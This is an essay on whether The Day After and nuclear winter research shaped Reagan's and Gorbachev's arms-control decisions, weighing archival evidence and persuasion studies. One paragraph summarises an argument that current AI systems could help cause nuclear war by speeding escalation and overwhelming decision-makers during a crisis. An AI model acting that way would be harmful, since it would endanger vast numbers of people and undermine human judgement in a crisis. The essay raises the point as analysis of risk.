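# Vivid imagery and nuclear winter science as influences on leaders in the 1980s

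## The nuclear standoff of the early 1980s and the claim to be tested

*The Day After* is an American television film about the effects of nuclear war on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, about a month after President Ronald Reagan had watched it at Camp David. That autumn, a group of scientists announced that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill much of the Earth after a nuclear war, an effect they called nuclear winter. On 8 December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which abolished a class of missiles. Gorbachev later said that nuclear winter models had moved him to act.

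In a popular account of these events, a film and a scientific finding changed the minds of two leaders and helped to end the arms race. Historians disagree about how much of this account is true. The answer also matters to people who worry about artificial intelligence, because they face the similar problem of bringing a large and partly hypothetical danger to the attention of those with the power to act on it.

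### Deterrence and the two arsenals

Both superpowers relied on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by being able to retaliate with unacceptable damage. A government considering a first strike has to ask how many of the other side's weapons would survive. If enough would survive to destroy its own cities, a first strike gains nothing, so neither side launches one. Deterrence therefore depends on the force left after an attack, and anything that threatens that force makes both governments nervous. Such threats include missiles accurate enough to hit other missiles in their silos and a shield that could stop the weakened retaliatory strike.

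The American stockpile held 23,305 warheads in 1983, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). That was down from 31,255 in 1967, and the number changed little through 1987. Soviet figures are outsiders' estimates. A yearly table reproduced in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* lists 35,804 Soviet warheads in 1983 and 45,000 in 1986. Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives just over 40,700 for 1986. The two 1986 figures differ because the higher one includes retired warheads not yet dismantled, which Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* puts at 4,277.

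The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), and most of the reduction since then came in the 1990s. So the Soviet stockpile kept growing for about three years after the film and the nuclear winter announcement. If these events helped to end the arms race, they did so slowly, through later agreements.

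### Missiles in Europe and a shield in space

The sharpest quarrel of the early 1980s concerned missiles in and around Europe. These had a shorter range than strategic weapons, which let one superpower hit the other's homeland from far away. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing old missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile and accurate, carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe from Soviet soil. NATO had no land-based missile of that range. Its ministers worried that if the only possible response to an SS-20 attack on a European city was an all-out American strike on the Soviet Union, Soviet leaders might doubt that any president would order it.

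On 12 December 1979 NATO adopted what became known as the dual-track decision. The communiqué, NATO (1979), set out a plan to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, 572 warheads in all. It also offered Moscow talks to limit such weapons on both sides. Deployment was to start at the end of 1983.

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. His administration suggested that it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", a phrase that Arkin, Burrows and colleagues quote. SDI could also be seen as a threat, because a shield that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that had survived an American first strike, which would leave the United States with less to fear from striking first. SDI later complicated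 nearly every negotiation of the decade.

### The freeze proposal

Many Americans wanted both governments to stop the arms race. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, the founder of a small research institute in Massachusetts, wrote a memorandum called "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", and the nuclear freeze movement grew out of it. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, her plan would have stopped both sides from making uranium and plutonium for weapons, testing weapons, assembling warheads, and testing, building or deploying nuclear missiles and additional nuclear bombers. Each side could maintain its existing weapons until later talks reduced their numbers. Forsberg thought a freeze was urgent because the coming generation of missiles would threaten the other side's forces and so make war more likely in a crisis.

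Reagan objected that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" and that a freeze would lock it in, leaving Moscow little reason to accept cuts. Some supporters of arms control also objected that a freeze, though simple in concept, would take years to negotiate and would leave the most dangerous weapons in place.

In an April 1982 poll, 74 percent of respondents favoured a nuclear freeze that bound both sides and that each could verify. That August the House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by 204 votes to 202, and in November voters approved freeze measures in 25 of the 28 states and localities that put one on the ballot. The House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, but with so many amendments that both supporters and opponents claimed victory. On 31 October 1983, three weeks before ABC showed *The Day After*, the Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes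 to 40. The movement was already large when the film aired, but it lacked the votes it needed in the Senate.

### Two sets of arms talks

American and Soviet negotiators held two separate sets of talks in Geneva. The talks on intermediate-range weapons began in November 1981. That month, Reagan made his opening offer, the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. The Soviet Union wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side, with British and French weapons included in the Western total, but the United States refused to count them.

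Reagan's officials gave conflicting accounts of whether they meant the zero option seriously. Lawrence Wittner, who interviewed many of them for an essay in Boston Review, heard from one arms control official that the administration chose it so that the talks would fail and the deployment could go ahead. Others denied this, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, apparently disliked the idea because he feared that Moscow would accept. The officials agreed that the proposal was a response to the huge protests then under way in Western Europe.

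The second negotiation, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), dealt with long-range arsenals. Reagan announced his proposal on 9 May 1982, and talks opened on 29 June (Wrenn 1982). In the proposal's first phase, each side would cut its ballistic missile warheads to equal levels at least a third below existing levels (Congressional Research Service 1982). Congress had some leverage because it kept refusing to pay for the full number of new MX missiles. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that winning the money required "an arms control policy worthy of the name".

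Both negotiations broke down late in 1983. The Soviet delegation left the intermediate-range talks on 23 November because the American missiles had begun to arrive, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The two governments held no talks on those missiles in 1984. In March 1985 they resumed negotiations in a single three-part forum covering intermediate-range weapons, strategic weapons, and defence and space.

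### A timeline, 1981 to 1987

The dates below for the intermediate-range negotiations come from the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, gives the same months for the summits and also gives the date of Gorbachev's rise to power.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 1981 | Reagan proposes the zero option; talks on intermediate-range missiles open that month |
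| 29 June 1982 | START opens in Geneva |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces SDI |
| September 1983 | Soviet air defences shoot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people |
| October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After*; scientists announce the nuclear winter findings |
| November 1983 | NATO rehearses the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83, which alarms some Soviet officials |
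| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 23 November 1983 | The Soviet delegation walks out of the intermediate-range talks |
| December 1983 | *Science* publishes the nuclear winter paper known as TTAPS, after its authors' initials |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev comes to power; the new three-part talks open |
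| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva |
| 15 January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Reykjavik |
| 28 February 1987 | The Soviet Union offers a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty in Washington |

So much happened in the autumn of 1983 that causes are hard to work out. If Reagan behaved differently in January 1984, the film is one possible reason, but so are the airliner, the NATO exercise, the collapse of the talks and the approach of an election. The long gap before later events also makes the film's influence hard to establish. Gorbachev came to power sixteen months after the broadcast, and the treaty came nearly three years after that.

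### What the treaty removed

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It entered into force on 1 June 1988 and gave the two countries three years to destroy the missiles, their launchers and related equipment. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website. All the Pershing IIs and SS-20s were destroyed. Each country could inspect the other's bases and continuously monitor one of its missile plants for up to 13 years.

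According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the superpowers had never before agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals, to eliminate an entire category of weapon or to allow such extensive inspection. The cut was a small share of the world's nuclear weapons. Counting one warhead per missile, the 2,692 missiles eliminated made up less than 4 percent of the 1986 total, though the share is somewhat higher because each SS-20 carried three warheads. The treaty did not cover intercontinental missiles or weapons carried by submarines and aircraft, and Reagan left office before there was a START treaty to sign.

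The INF Treaty's terms also look much like the zero option of 1981, extended to shorter-range missiles. Reagan had proposed the core of the bargain two years before he saw *The Day After*. Much of what needs explaining is therefore why Moscow came to accept it and why Reagan still wanted it by then.

### The film and what people claim for it

*The Day After* follows families, students, a doctor and an airman in and around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City as a crisis over Germany turns into a full nuclear exchange. The survivors sicken and starve while public order collapses. Brandon Stoddard of ABC conceived the film, Edward Hume wrote it and Nicholas Meyer directed it. *The Power of Movies, Then and Now* (Intondi, 2024) reports that Stoddard got the idea from *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about a nuclear reactor accident, and from John Hersey's book *Hiroshima*.

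David Craig, a professor of communication at the University of Southern California and a former producer of television films, makes the case for the film's influence in his book *Apocalypse Television: How The Day After Helped End the Cold War*. In *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, Craig (2023) writes that Reagan took a threatening stance on nuclear weapons until late 1983, when the events of that autumn, "including the impact of watching *The Day After*", produced a "stark reversal" in his words and policy. Craig argues that this reversal, with a new Soviet leader in place, opened the way to the end of the arms race. He sets the film beside the freeze movement and the scientists' warnings of nuclear winter. With Gorbachev's later remarks about the climate models included, the full claim is that vivid images influenced Reagan and credible science influenced Gorbachev, leading to the treaty.

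Craig is more cautious in an interview for USC Annenberg's *Meet the Author*, calling the film "more like the last straw" and one part of a collective effort. In this account, Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along, and the film's reception gave him "license – and cover" to say so. This is a different theory from the essay's, in which the film influenced Reagan directly. In the interview's version, the film worked mostly through its effect on the public, and Reagan's opinion of nuclear weapons need not have changed.

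### The argument in four premises

To say that a message influenced a leader's decision is to say four things, which together make up the influence argument:

1. The leader was exposed to the message.
2. It changed what he felt or believed.
3. That change altered a decision.
4. The decision would otherwise have been different.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, taking the earlier ones as given, should be only about 41 percent sure that all four are true. The argument also needs separate support for each leader and each message, since good evidence about a film's effect on Reagan is not evidence about a climate model's effect on Gorbachev.

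Exposure is the easiest to check, because a diary entry or briefing paper from before the decision in question is enough to show it. Reagan undoubtedly saw *The Day After*. For nuclear winter, one has to establish what reached each leader, which might have been the paper itself, an adviser's summary or just a headline. A lack of records is only weak evidence against exposure, because leaders hear plenty that nobody writes down.

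Showing that a leader changed his mind requires evidence of what he thought before and after. Private records from the time, such as the diary entry in which Reagan wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed", are better evidence than memoirs from after the Cold War, when everyone involved had reason to appear far-sighted. But the film could have depressed Reagan without changing his opinions. The strongest evidence against such a change would be an earlier statement of the supposedly new opinion. Intondi suggests that the film and the protest movement helped to bring Reagan round to his famous argument that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But Wittner points out that Reagan had said exactly that in a radio address on 17 April 1982, a year and a half before he saw the film.

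The best evidence that the film or the finding changed a decision would be minutes, an instruction or a speech draft in which the leader gives it as a reason. A sharp change of policy soon afterwards, against the advice of his staff, would be weaker evidence. The most obvious decision to examine is the deployment of Pershing missiles to Europe, which went ahead on schedule, as Craig concedes. His case survives this because NATO had committed itself four years earlier, and backing out would have humiliated the allied governments that had resisted their own protesters. But anyone defending the claim has to name some other decision that changed, and Craig proposes the turn to diplomacy in early 1984.

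The hardest part to test is whether the decision would have been different without the message, since no archive can record what didn't happen. The evidence has to come from what officials planned before the message arrived and from how strong the other causes were. A cause that could have produced the treaty by itself weakens the claim, however deeply the film moved Reagan. President George Bush offered one such cause in 1992, when he credited "peace through strength", meaning the American military buildup. Gorbachev and two other senior Soviet figures have denied that American arms intimidated them, though they too had a reputation to protect. Wittner offers another cause, protest in America and Europe, which put pressure on the White House through Congress and frightened allies. His evidence is better than Bush's campaign-year claim, because much of it comes from officials who had fought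 the protesters and had no obvious reason to flatter them. Although the film could have mattered indirectly, by adding to the public fear those officials were trying to calm, Wittner explains the treaty without it.

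## Vividness, credibility and salience, and what research finds about their effects

The second premise of the influence argument is that a message changed what the leader felt or believed. Either can change without the other. A film, for example, can frighten a leader without teaching him anything. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether striking, concrete messages change people's minds, and have mostly found small effects. Researchers have studied leaders much less, and have relied on archives instead of laboratory experiments.

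### Three terms

Information is vivid when it is concrete, emotionally engaging and close to the recipient in time, in space or to the senses. This idea comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who described it in 1980. Credibility is how much the recipient trusts a claim because of its evidence or source. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much attention it gets, whatever the person believes about it.

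Vividness, credibility and salience can easily occur separately. *Them!*, a 1954 film about giant ants bred by atomic tests, is vivid, but no adult viewer believes it. A defence ministry's table of expected deaths, city by city, may be as credible as such figures can be, yet an official can read it and forget it within hours. Someone in San Francisco may fully accept that a great earthquake is coming and go years without thinking about it. A small tremor would remind her of the earthquake without giving her much new reason to believe it is coming.

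Most adults in 1983 already knew that a nuclear war would kill millions of people, so *The Day After* could do little to change that belief but much more to change how often people thought about it. The nuclear winter claim was new, so it could change what people believed more than how often they thought about nuclear war, and its effect depended on whether they trusted the calculation.

A film about nuclear war can affect an official without changing his decisions. He could watch the film, believe all of it, lose sleep over it and still approve a missile deployment because he thinks the missiles make war less likely. Supporters of deterrence and supporters of the freeze were both afraid of nuclear war, but they disagreed about what would prevent it.

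### How vivid information might work

One explanation is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Someone who has watched a city burn on television can easily recall the scene, so nuclear war seems more likely to them, even though its probability has not changed.

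If this is right, vividness should matter most after some time, when people have forgotten the dull material. The evidence is mixed. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes one experiment in which vivid information influenced judgments only after a delay. In another, photographs improved people's memory and changed their conclusions, but the better memory did not explain the change in conclusions.

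People also rely on feeling when they judge risk, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. They judge a danger by how much they dread it instead of estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Feeling can either raise or lower support for using nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which the affect heuristic was among the mechanisms that raised support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. A picture of dead soldiers and a picture of a burning city could therefore move the same person towards opposite policies, so knowing that an image moved a leader is not enough to tell which policy it favoured.

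Concern also fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect called psychic numbing. As a purely illustrative example, if concern grew with the square root of the death toll, a hundred million deaths would cause only ten thousand times as much concern as one. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2018), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin apply the idea to nuclear decisions. They open with the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi's admission that he would risk his life for one suffering man but talked impersonally about a hundred million dead. Psychic numbing would explain why a story about a few families in Kansas might move someone who is unmoved by a casualty estimate.

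Psychic numbing is hard to isolate in a survey. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a survey in which Americans most often chose an option that would cause 100,000 Iranian casualties, and many accepted a nuclear strike to save a much smaller number of Americans. NTI attributes these answers partly to psychic numbing and partly to people valuing members of their own group more highly, but the second factor alone could produce the same answers.

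Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026, Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could cause such a war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information during a crisis. The danger of overload is largely a matter of salience. A president with minutes to decide can attend to only a few things, and whatever a computer puts at the top of the screen may draw attention away from the rest, including the number of people who would die.

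### Experiments on vivid messages

Nisbett and Ross claimed that vivid, concrete information influences people more than pallid, abstract statements do, but experimenters had surprising trouble confirming this. In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory studies and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". They attributed much of the confusion to researchers making messages vivid in too many loosely defined ways.

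Some later experiments cast more doubt on the theory that vividness persuades. In two 1988 studies by Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages did not change attitudes more than less vivid ones did. Historians therefore have reason to be cautious when a critic or White House aide recalls that a film must have changed minds, because that person may only be reporting how persuasive it looked. In 1993 Frey and Eagly found that listeners agreed less with a concretely worded editorial than with an abstract one, apparently because the colourful details distracted them from the argument.

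Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, tried to explain why vividness sometimes makes a message more persuasive, sometimes makes it less so, and often has no effect. In their account, a vivid message leads people to recall more of their existing thoughts about the subject, and the result depends on whether those thoughts favour the message. If so, a film about nuclear war could strengthen a viewer's existing opinion, whether he wanted a nuclear freeze or more missiles.

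Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments in which a total of 7,575 participants were randomly assigned to a vivid or a dull version of a message. The effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations (*d*), was 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for stated intentions. With a *d* of 0.31, the average person in the vivid group scores higher than about 62 percent of the dull group, compared with 50 percent if vividness had no effect.

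Even that probably overstates the effect of vividness. One Dutch comparison of personal stories with statistics had produced an effect of 2.22, and when Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They say this left their findings unchanged, and both averages did stay above zero, but the effects had shrunk by almost half. Their plots also suggested that small studies were more likely to be published when they found large effects, though a formal test fell just short of significance. Vividness influenced attitudes less on threatening topics than on pleasant ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to influence people with a film about nuclear war.

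Three of the 43 experiments come fairly close to the contrast between a television film and a climate model. In these, Blondé and Girandola tested a photograph against a scientific diagram in health messages for French students. The photograph had more effect on attitudes in two experiments, with 93 and 77 students (*d* = 0.54 and 0.45). In the third and largest, with 142 students, it had no more effect than the diagram.

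### Frightening messages and what to do about the danger

There is more research on fear appeals, and it applies more directly to warnings. A fear appeal is a message that tells people what harm they will suffer unless they do what it recommends. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined experiments on 248 separate samples, totalling 27,372 people, and averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

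| Type of message or audience | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 |
| With a statement that the recommended action is feasible or works | 0.43 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 |
| Recommending a single action | 0.43 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 |
| Text | 0.36 |
| Pictures or video | 0.20 |
| University students | 0.34 |
| General population | 0.14 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired, contrary to a common belief among health campaigners. But in the 21 samples that allowed a fair test, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Pictures and video also did no better than text. The estimated effect was larger for text, but the margins of error overlap.

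The messages frightened people much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked about fear, it rose by one standard deviation, more than three times the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

Offering an effective action roughly doubled the effect of frightening messages. Psychologists use the term efficacy for people's belief that they can carry out the action and that it will work. Researchers disagree about how necessary it is. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages still did some good without it. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used stricter criteria, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Behaviour alone is a closer match to a leader's decision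 than an average that mixes attitudes with behaviour, but six studies are weak evidence for such a firm rule.

On either reading, a warning about nuclear war should have more effect when it comes with a workable proposal. The freeze movement offered its supporters one such proposal, but a president had many more options, and his advisers disagreed about which would work.

The gap between attitudes and behaviour also appears in research on vaccination. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on attitudes and on how people took in information than on intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki added a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus, and vaccine uptake did not change.

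Researchers have studied credibility less than one might expect. Tannenbaum and colleagues wanted to test whether a trusted source makes a fear appeal stronger, but too few experimenters had described their sources. The handful of experiments in their data that varied the source had mixed results. In Japan, Fukada (1975) found effects of 0.58 and 0.89 with a credible source, against −0.19 and 0.31 with a less credible one. The higher figure in each pair came from messages that also offered an effective action. Umeh (2012) found a smaller advantage for the credible source, while de Hoog and colleagues (2008) found a slight disadvantage, with only 30 people in each comparison. These experiments give only limited support to the idea that credible science persuades better.

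### Leaders and their personal impressions

Vividness seems to matter more in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013) of how leaders judge their adversaries. She asked how a government decides whether a rival state means to expand, seize opportunities as they arise or leave things as they are. Standard theories in her field predict that leaders will rely on signals that are hard to fake. In one version these are changes in the rival's military forces, and in another they are actions that require a sacrifice, such as pulling out of a foreign war or signing an arms treaty with real verification.

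Yarhi-Milo's selective attention thesis holds that leaders often pass over such signals in favour of vivid information, above all their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. Leaders remember these impressions because they are first-hand and emotional, while a count of missiles is abstract even when it is reliable. The thesis also holds that intelligence agencies infer intentions from weapons, because they have spent years tracking them and become expert at it.

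She tested it on three cases: Jimmy Carter's administration as relations with Moscow collapsed, Reagan's second term, and Neville Chamberlain's government facing Nazi Germany. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews. For each case, she checked whether assessments of the adversary changed when each theory predicted they would, and which evidence leaders and analysts cited to explain their views.

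Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention and only mixed support for the rival theories, even though two of the cases should have been easy for the rivals. Germany rearmed at an unprecedented rate in the 1930s, which should have favored the theory based on military forces. Gorbachev made a series of very costly concessions, which should have favored the theory based on actions. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Intuition vs. Intelligence*, she illustrates selective attention with Reagan, who largely disregarded intelligence reports that Gorbachev's accommodating manner was a ploy.

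Yarhi-Milo's account of leaders calls for caution because it combines vividness with two other influences, the leader's existing view of the adversary and his own theories about how states behave. *Summary and Implications*, the concluding chapter of her 2014 book, again lists all three. A leader who ignores an intelligence report may be relying on a personal meeting instead, or he may dislike a report that contradicts him. Yarhi-Milo also concedes that her hypothesis cannot predict when a leader will change his mind, which makes it harder to refute. In the Carter case, she grants that the intelligence assessments fit the military-forces theory as well as her own.

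Another objection is that meetings provide real information. Reagan spent many hours with Gorbachev and could watch how he argued, what he conceded and whether he kept his word afterwards. Giving weight to what he saw may have been good judgment. The concessions and the summits also came in the same years, so it is hard to tell which convinced Reagan. Checking the reasons leaders gave helps only if they understood their own reasons and stated them honestly.

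The thesis also supports the popular story about the film less than it seems to. Yarhi-Milo studied how leaders read an adversary's intentions and left the effect on policy to other work. Unlike a private talk with Gorbachev, which is a vivid source of information about him, a television drama set in Kansas gives a president no information about what Moscow intends. All three of her cases also concern Western democracies, because the records from their adversaries were too poor, so she did not test how Soviet leaders responded to information.

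### From students to heads of government

The experiments included almost no one comparable to a president. Students were the participants in 81 percent of the vividness studies, and 202 of the 248 fear-appeal samples received messages about health. Surveys of people who watched *The Day After* and more recent tests of messages about AI risk also studied the public rather than leaders.

Leaders differ from study participants in some ways that suggest they would be harder to influence. In about four-fifths of the fear-appeal samples, researchers measured the result on the same day, so most of the effects come from a single message that was still fresh. A president hears competing messages for months before he decides. He also tends to have firm opinions already and a staff who will challenge any sudden new one.

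Other differences point the opposite way. A president has limited attention, and if nuclear war occupies it for a week, other issues get less. He can also act with one instruction, such as ordering a study or offering talks, and fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single action.

The averages also hide wide variation. Tannenbaum and colleagues list a sample of smokers from 1966 in which the effect was −1.57, a severe backfire, and another sample with an effect of 3.01. The experiments therefore cannot rule out that one film deeply affected one president. But they suggest that such an effect would be unusual, so claiming it requires stronger evidence than the fact that the film upset him.

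## Reagan's response to The Day After, compared with his response to WarGames

In 1983 Reagan watched two films about nuclear war, *WarGames* and *The Day After*, at Camp David within about four months, which makes the difference in what followed easier to study. In June he saw *WarGames*, a thriller in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security. He wrote about *The Day After* in his diary on the day he watched it, so readers can compare that entry with later accounts of his reaction.

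### What Reagan believed before October 1983

Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, writes in *TWELVE WORDS THAT CHANGED MY LIFE* that Reagan came to power believing a nuclear war was "winnable" with at most twenty million dead, and that the film shocked him out of this belief.

Some of Reagan's officials suggested that people could survive a nuclear war. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, quotes Thomas K. Jones, a deputy under-secretary of defence, who thought people could survive in ditches covered with doors and dirt if there were "enough shovels to go around". But the evidence about Reagan himself suggests that he disagreed.

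In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, Reagan, then a film actor and a liberal Democrat, agreed to read an anti-nuclear poem at political events in Hollywood, but his studio, Warner Brothers, objected that this would break his contract. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, argues that Reagan loathed nuclear weapons from then on and never stopped wanting to abolish them, but the record is patchier than that. Anderson and Anderson, whose book *Reagan's Secret War* is just as sympathetic to him, found no record of Reagan discussing the immorality of nuclear weapons in the 22 years after 1945. In 1967 he told students at Eureka College, his old college, that his generation had "brought a permanent terror to the world". In 1976 he warned the Republican convention about missiles that could destroy the civilised world in minutes, but he did not call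 for abolition in either passage.

Lettow adds that Reagan, while governor of California, often told aides that nuclear weapons should be abolished. He also came to believe that the biblical story of Armageddon foretold a nuclear war, which he thought was close but avoidable. If so, he had a vivid picture of the end of civilisation long before ABC made The Day After.

The evidence gets much better in 1982. Anderson and Anderson date Reagan's first recorded public wish to eliminate all nuclear weapons to 23 March 1982, when he spoke to editors of the New York Post of "realistically reducing" and then, after a pause, "if not totally eliminating the nuclear weapons". They treat this as the day he became an abolitionist, but half a sentence at the end of an answer about Soviet rearmament is weak evidence for that. He was clearer within weeks. On 21 April he wrote to a woman in West Virginia that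 both sides "must reduce and hopefully eliminate nuclear weapons", though America could not do it alone. On 10 May he told high-school students in Chicago that the ultimate goal was "getting rid of them forever".

Reagan may only have been trying to calm the public when he declared in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won. Wittner counts the declaration among several changes of rhetoric that the administration made under pressure from protesters, and Reagan used the same occasion to tell those protesters "I'm with you". His public statements from that spring are therefore poor evidence of what he privately thought.

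The then top-secret minutes of a National Security Council meeting on 21 April 1982 are better evidence. After a discussion of the American position for the START talks, Reagan said it was too bad that they could not do in START what they had done on intermediate-range missiles, or what President Eisenhower had proposed "on all nuclear weapons". Nobody took up the remark. Reagan had no protesters to please in that meeting, and his advisers mostly thought abolition was a bad idea.

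Reagan then added that America first needed "to restore the balance". He saw no contradiction in wanting both to abolish nuclear weapons and to build more of them. Lettow traces this to Reagan's argument, made as early as 1963, that an arms race would strain the Soviet economy and technology until Moscow agreed to deep cuts. The strategy may have been reckless, but it makes any claim that Reagan was converted harder to support. His support for new missiles in 1983 and his talk of abolition in 1984 don't show that he had been relaxed about nuclear war or that he had changed his mind.

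Lettow and the Andersons admire Reagan, but Wilson was initially more sceptical. In *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, Wilson (2025) says he doubted Lettow's thesis when he first read it. He compiles the State Department's official documentary history of the period, and the records have since convinced him that Reagan was committed to abolishing nuclear weapons. One of his examples is Reagan's speech to the Japanese parliament on 11 November 1983, about a dream of seeing nuclear weapons "banished from the face of the Earth". Reagan gave the speech a month after he watched *The Day After*, but he had been saying much the same for over a year, so the speech doesn't show that the film changed his views.

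Anderson and Anderson count more than 150 occasions in Reagan's last seven years as president when he spoke of the need to eliminate nuclear weapons. If he spoke of it much more often after October 1983, that would support the view that *The Day After* influenced him, but a single total doesn't show whether he did.

Reagan had also heard official estimates of how many people would die. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes the outline of a 1982 briefing for him, which included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans without civil defence. A film could show him individual victims and their town, but he already knew the scale of the disaster.

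### The missile defence speech

Reagan's announcement of SDI in March 1983 is the strongest sign that he was already unhappy with deterrence. He presented missile defence as an alternative to it. In a remark from that year quoted by the Hoover Institution, he compared the superpowers to people facing each other across a table, "each with a cocked gun".

Lettow and Time disagree about how Reagan came to pursue missile defence. In Lettow's account, the idea was Reagan's own. He had learned about missile defence on a 1967 visit to the Livermore weapons laboratory and liked the idea, but disliked that the defences of the time used nuclear warheads to destroy incoming missiles. As president, he won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, and kept the State and Defense Departments out of the planning because he expected them to obstruct it.

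Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* gives Reagan's aides a larger role. Robert McFarlane, then on the National Security Council staff, put his own views into a briefing paper under the name of Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy. Watkins made the case to Reagan at a lunch with the Joint Chiefs on 11 February 1983. McFarlane then asked Watkins whether the research could lead to systems America could deploy, and Watkins said it could.

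Both accounts could be true, since advisers can more easily persuade a president to do something he has wanted for years. In either case, Reagan committed to making nuclear weapons obsolete seven months before he saw The Day After.

### What he wrote in his diary

Craig reports that Reagan asked to see *The Day After* over the objections of his chief of staff. This establishes the first premise of the influence argument, that he saw the film, but it also suggests that nuclear war was already on his mind, so his response is not a neutral test of the film's influence.

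Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* on the morning of 10 October 1983. He wrote in his diary that day that the film has Lawrence, Kansas, "wiped out in a nuclear war with Russia", and that it was "powerfully done" and worth all of its $7 million. He called it "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". He also noted that ABC had sold none of its 25 advertising spots, and that he could see why. He couldn't tell whether the film would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was that the country had "to do all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

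Accounts of the film's influence usually quote the words "greatly depressed" from Reagan's diary entry. He did not write that the film had changed his mind about nuclear policy, though many accounts say he did. The one conclusion he drew was that America needed a deterrent and had to prevent war, and he had held both views for years. At Eureka College in May 1982, he had already called it his duty as president to make sure "the ultimate nightmare never occurs". KCUR (2023), a Kansas City radio station, reported that the film "swayed" him, but the entry shows no clear change in his views.

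Craig's side could reasonably reply that people seldom notice their opinions changing on the day it happens, and that Reagan's entries were brief. His wish "to see there is never a nuclear war" might have started a change that took months to show, and the October entry alone can't rule this out.

Reagan mentioned the film again five weeks later, which weakens that reply. In his diary entry of 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he noted that his secretary of state, George Shultz, would appear on ABC straight after the film. "We know it's 'anti-nuke' propaganda", he wrote, but the administration would "take it over" and say it showed why "we must keep on doing what we're doing". That day he also received a sobering briefing on American war plans, which he had requested two years before seeing the film.

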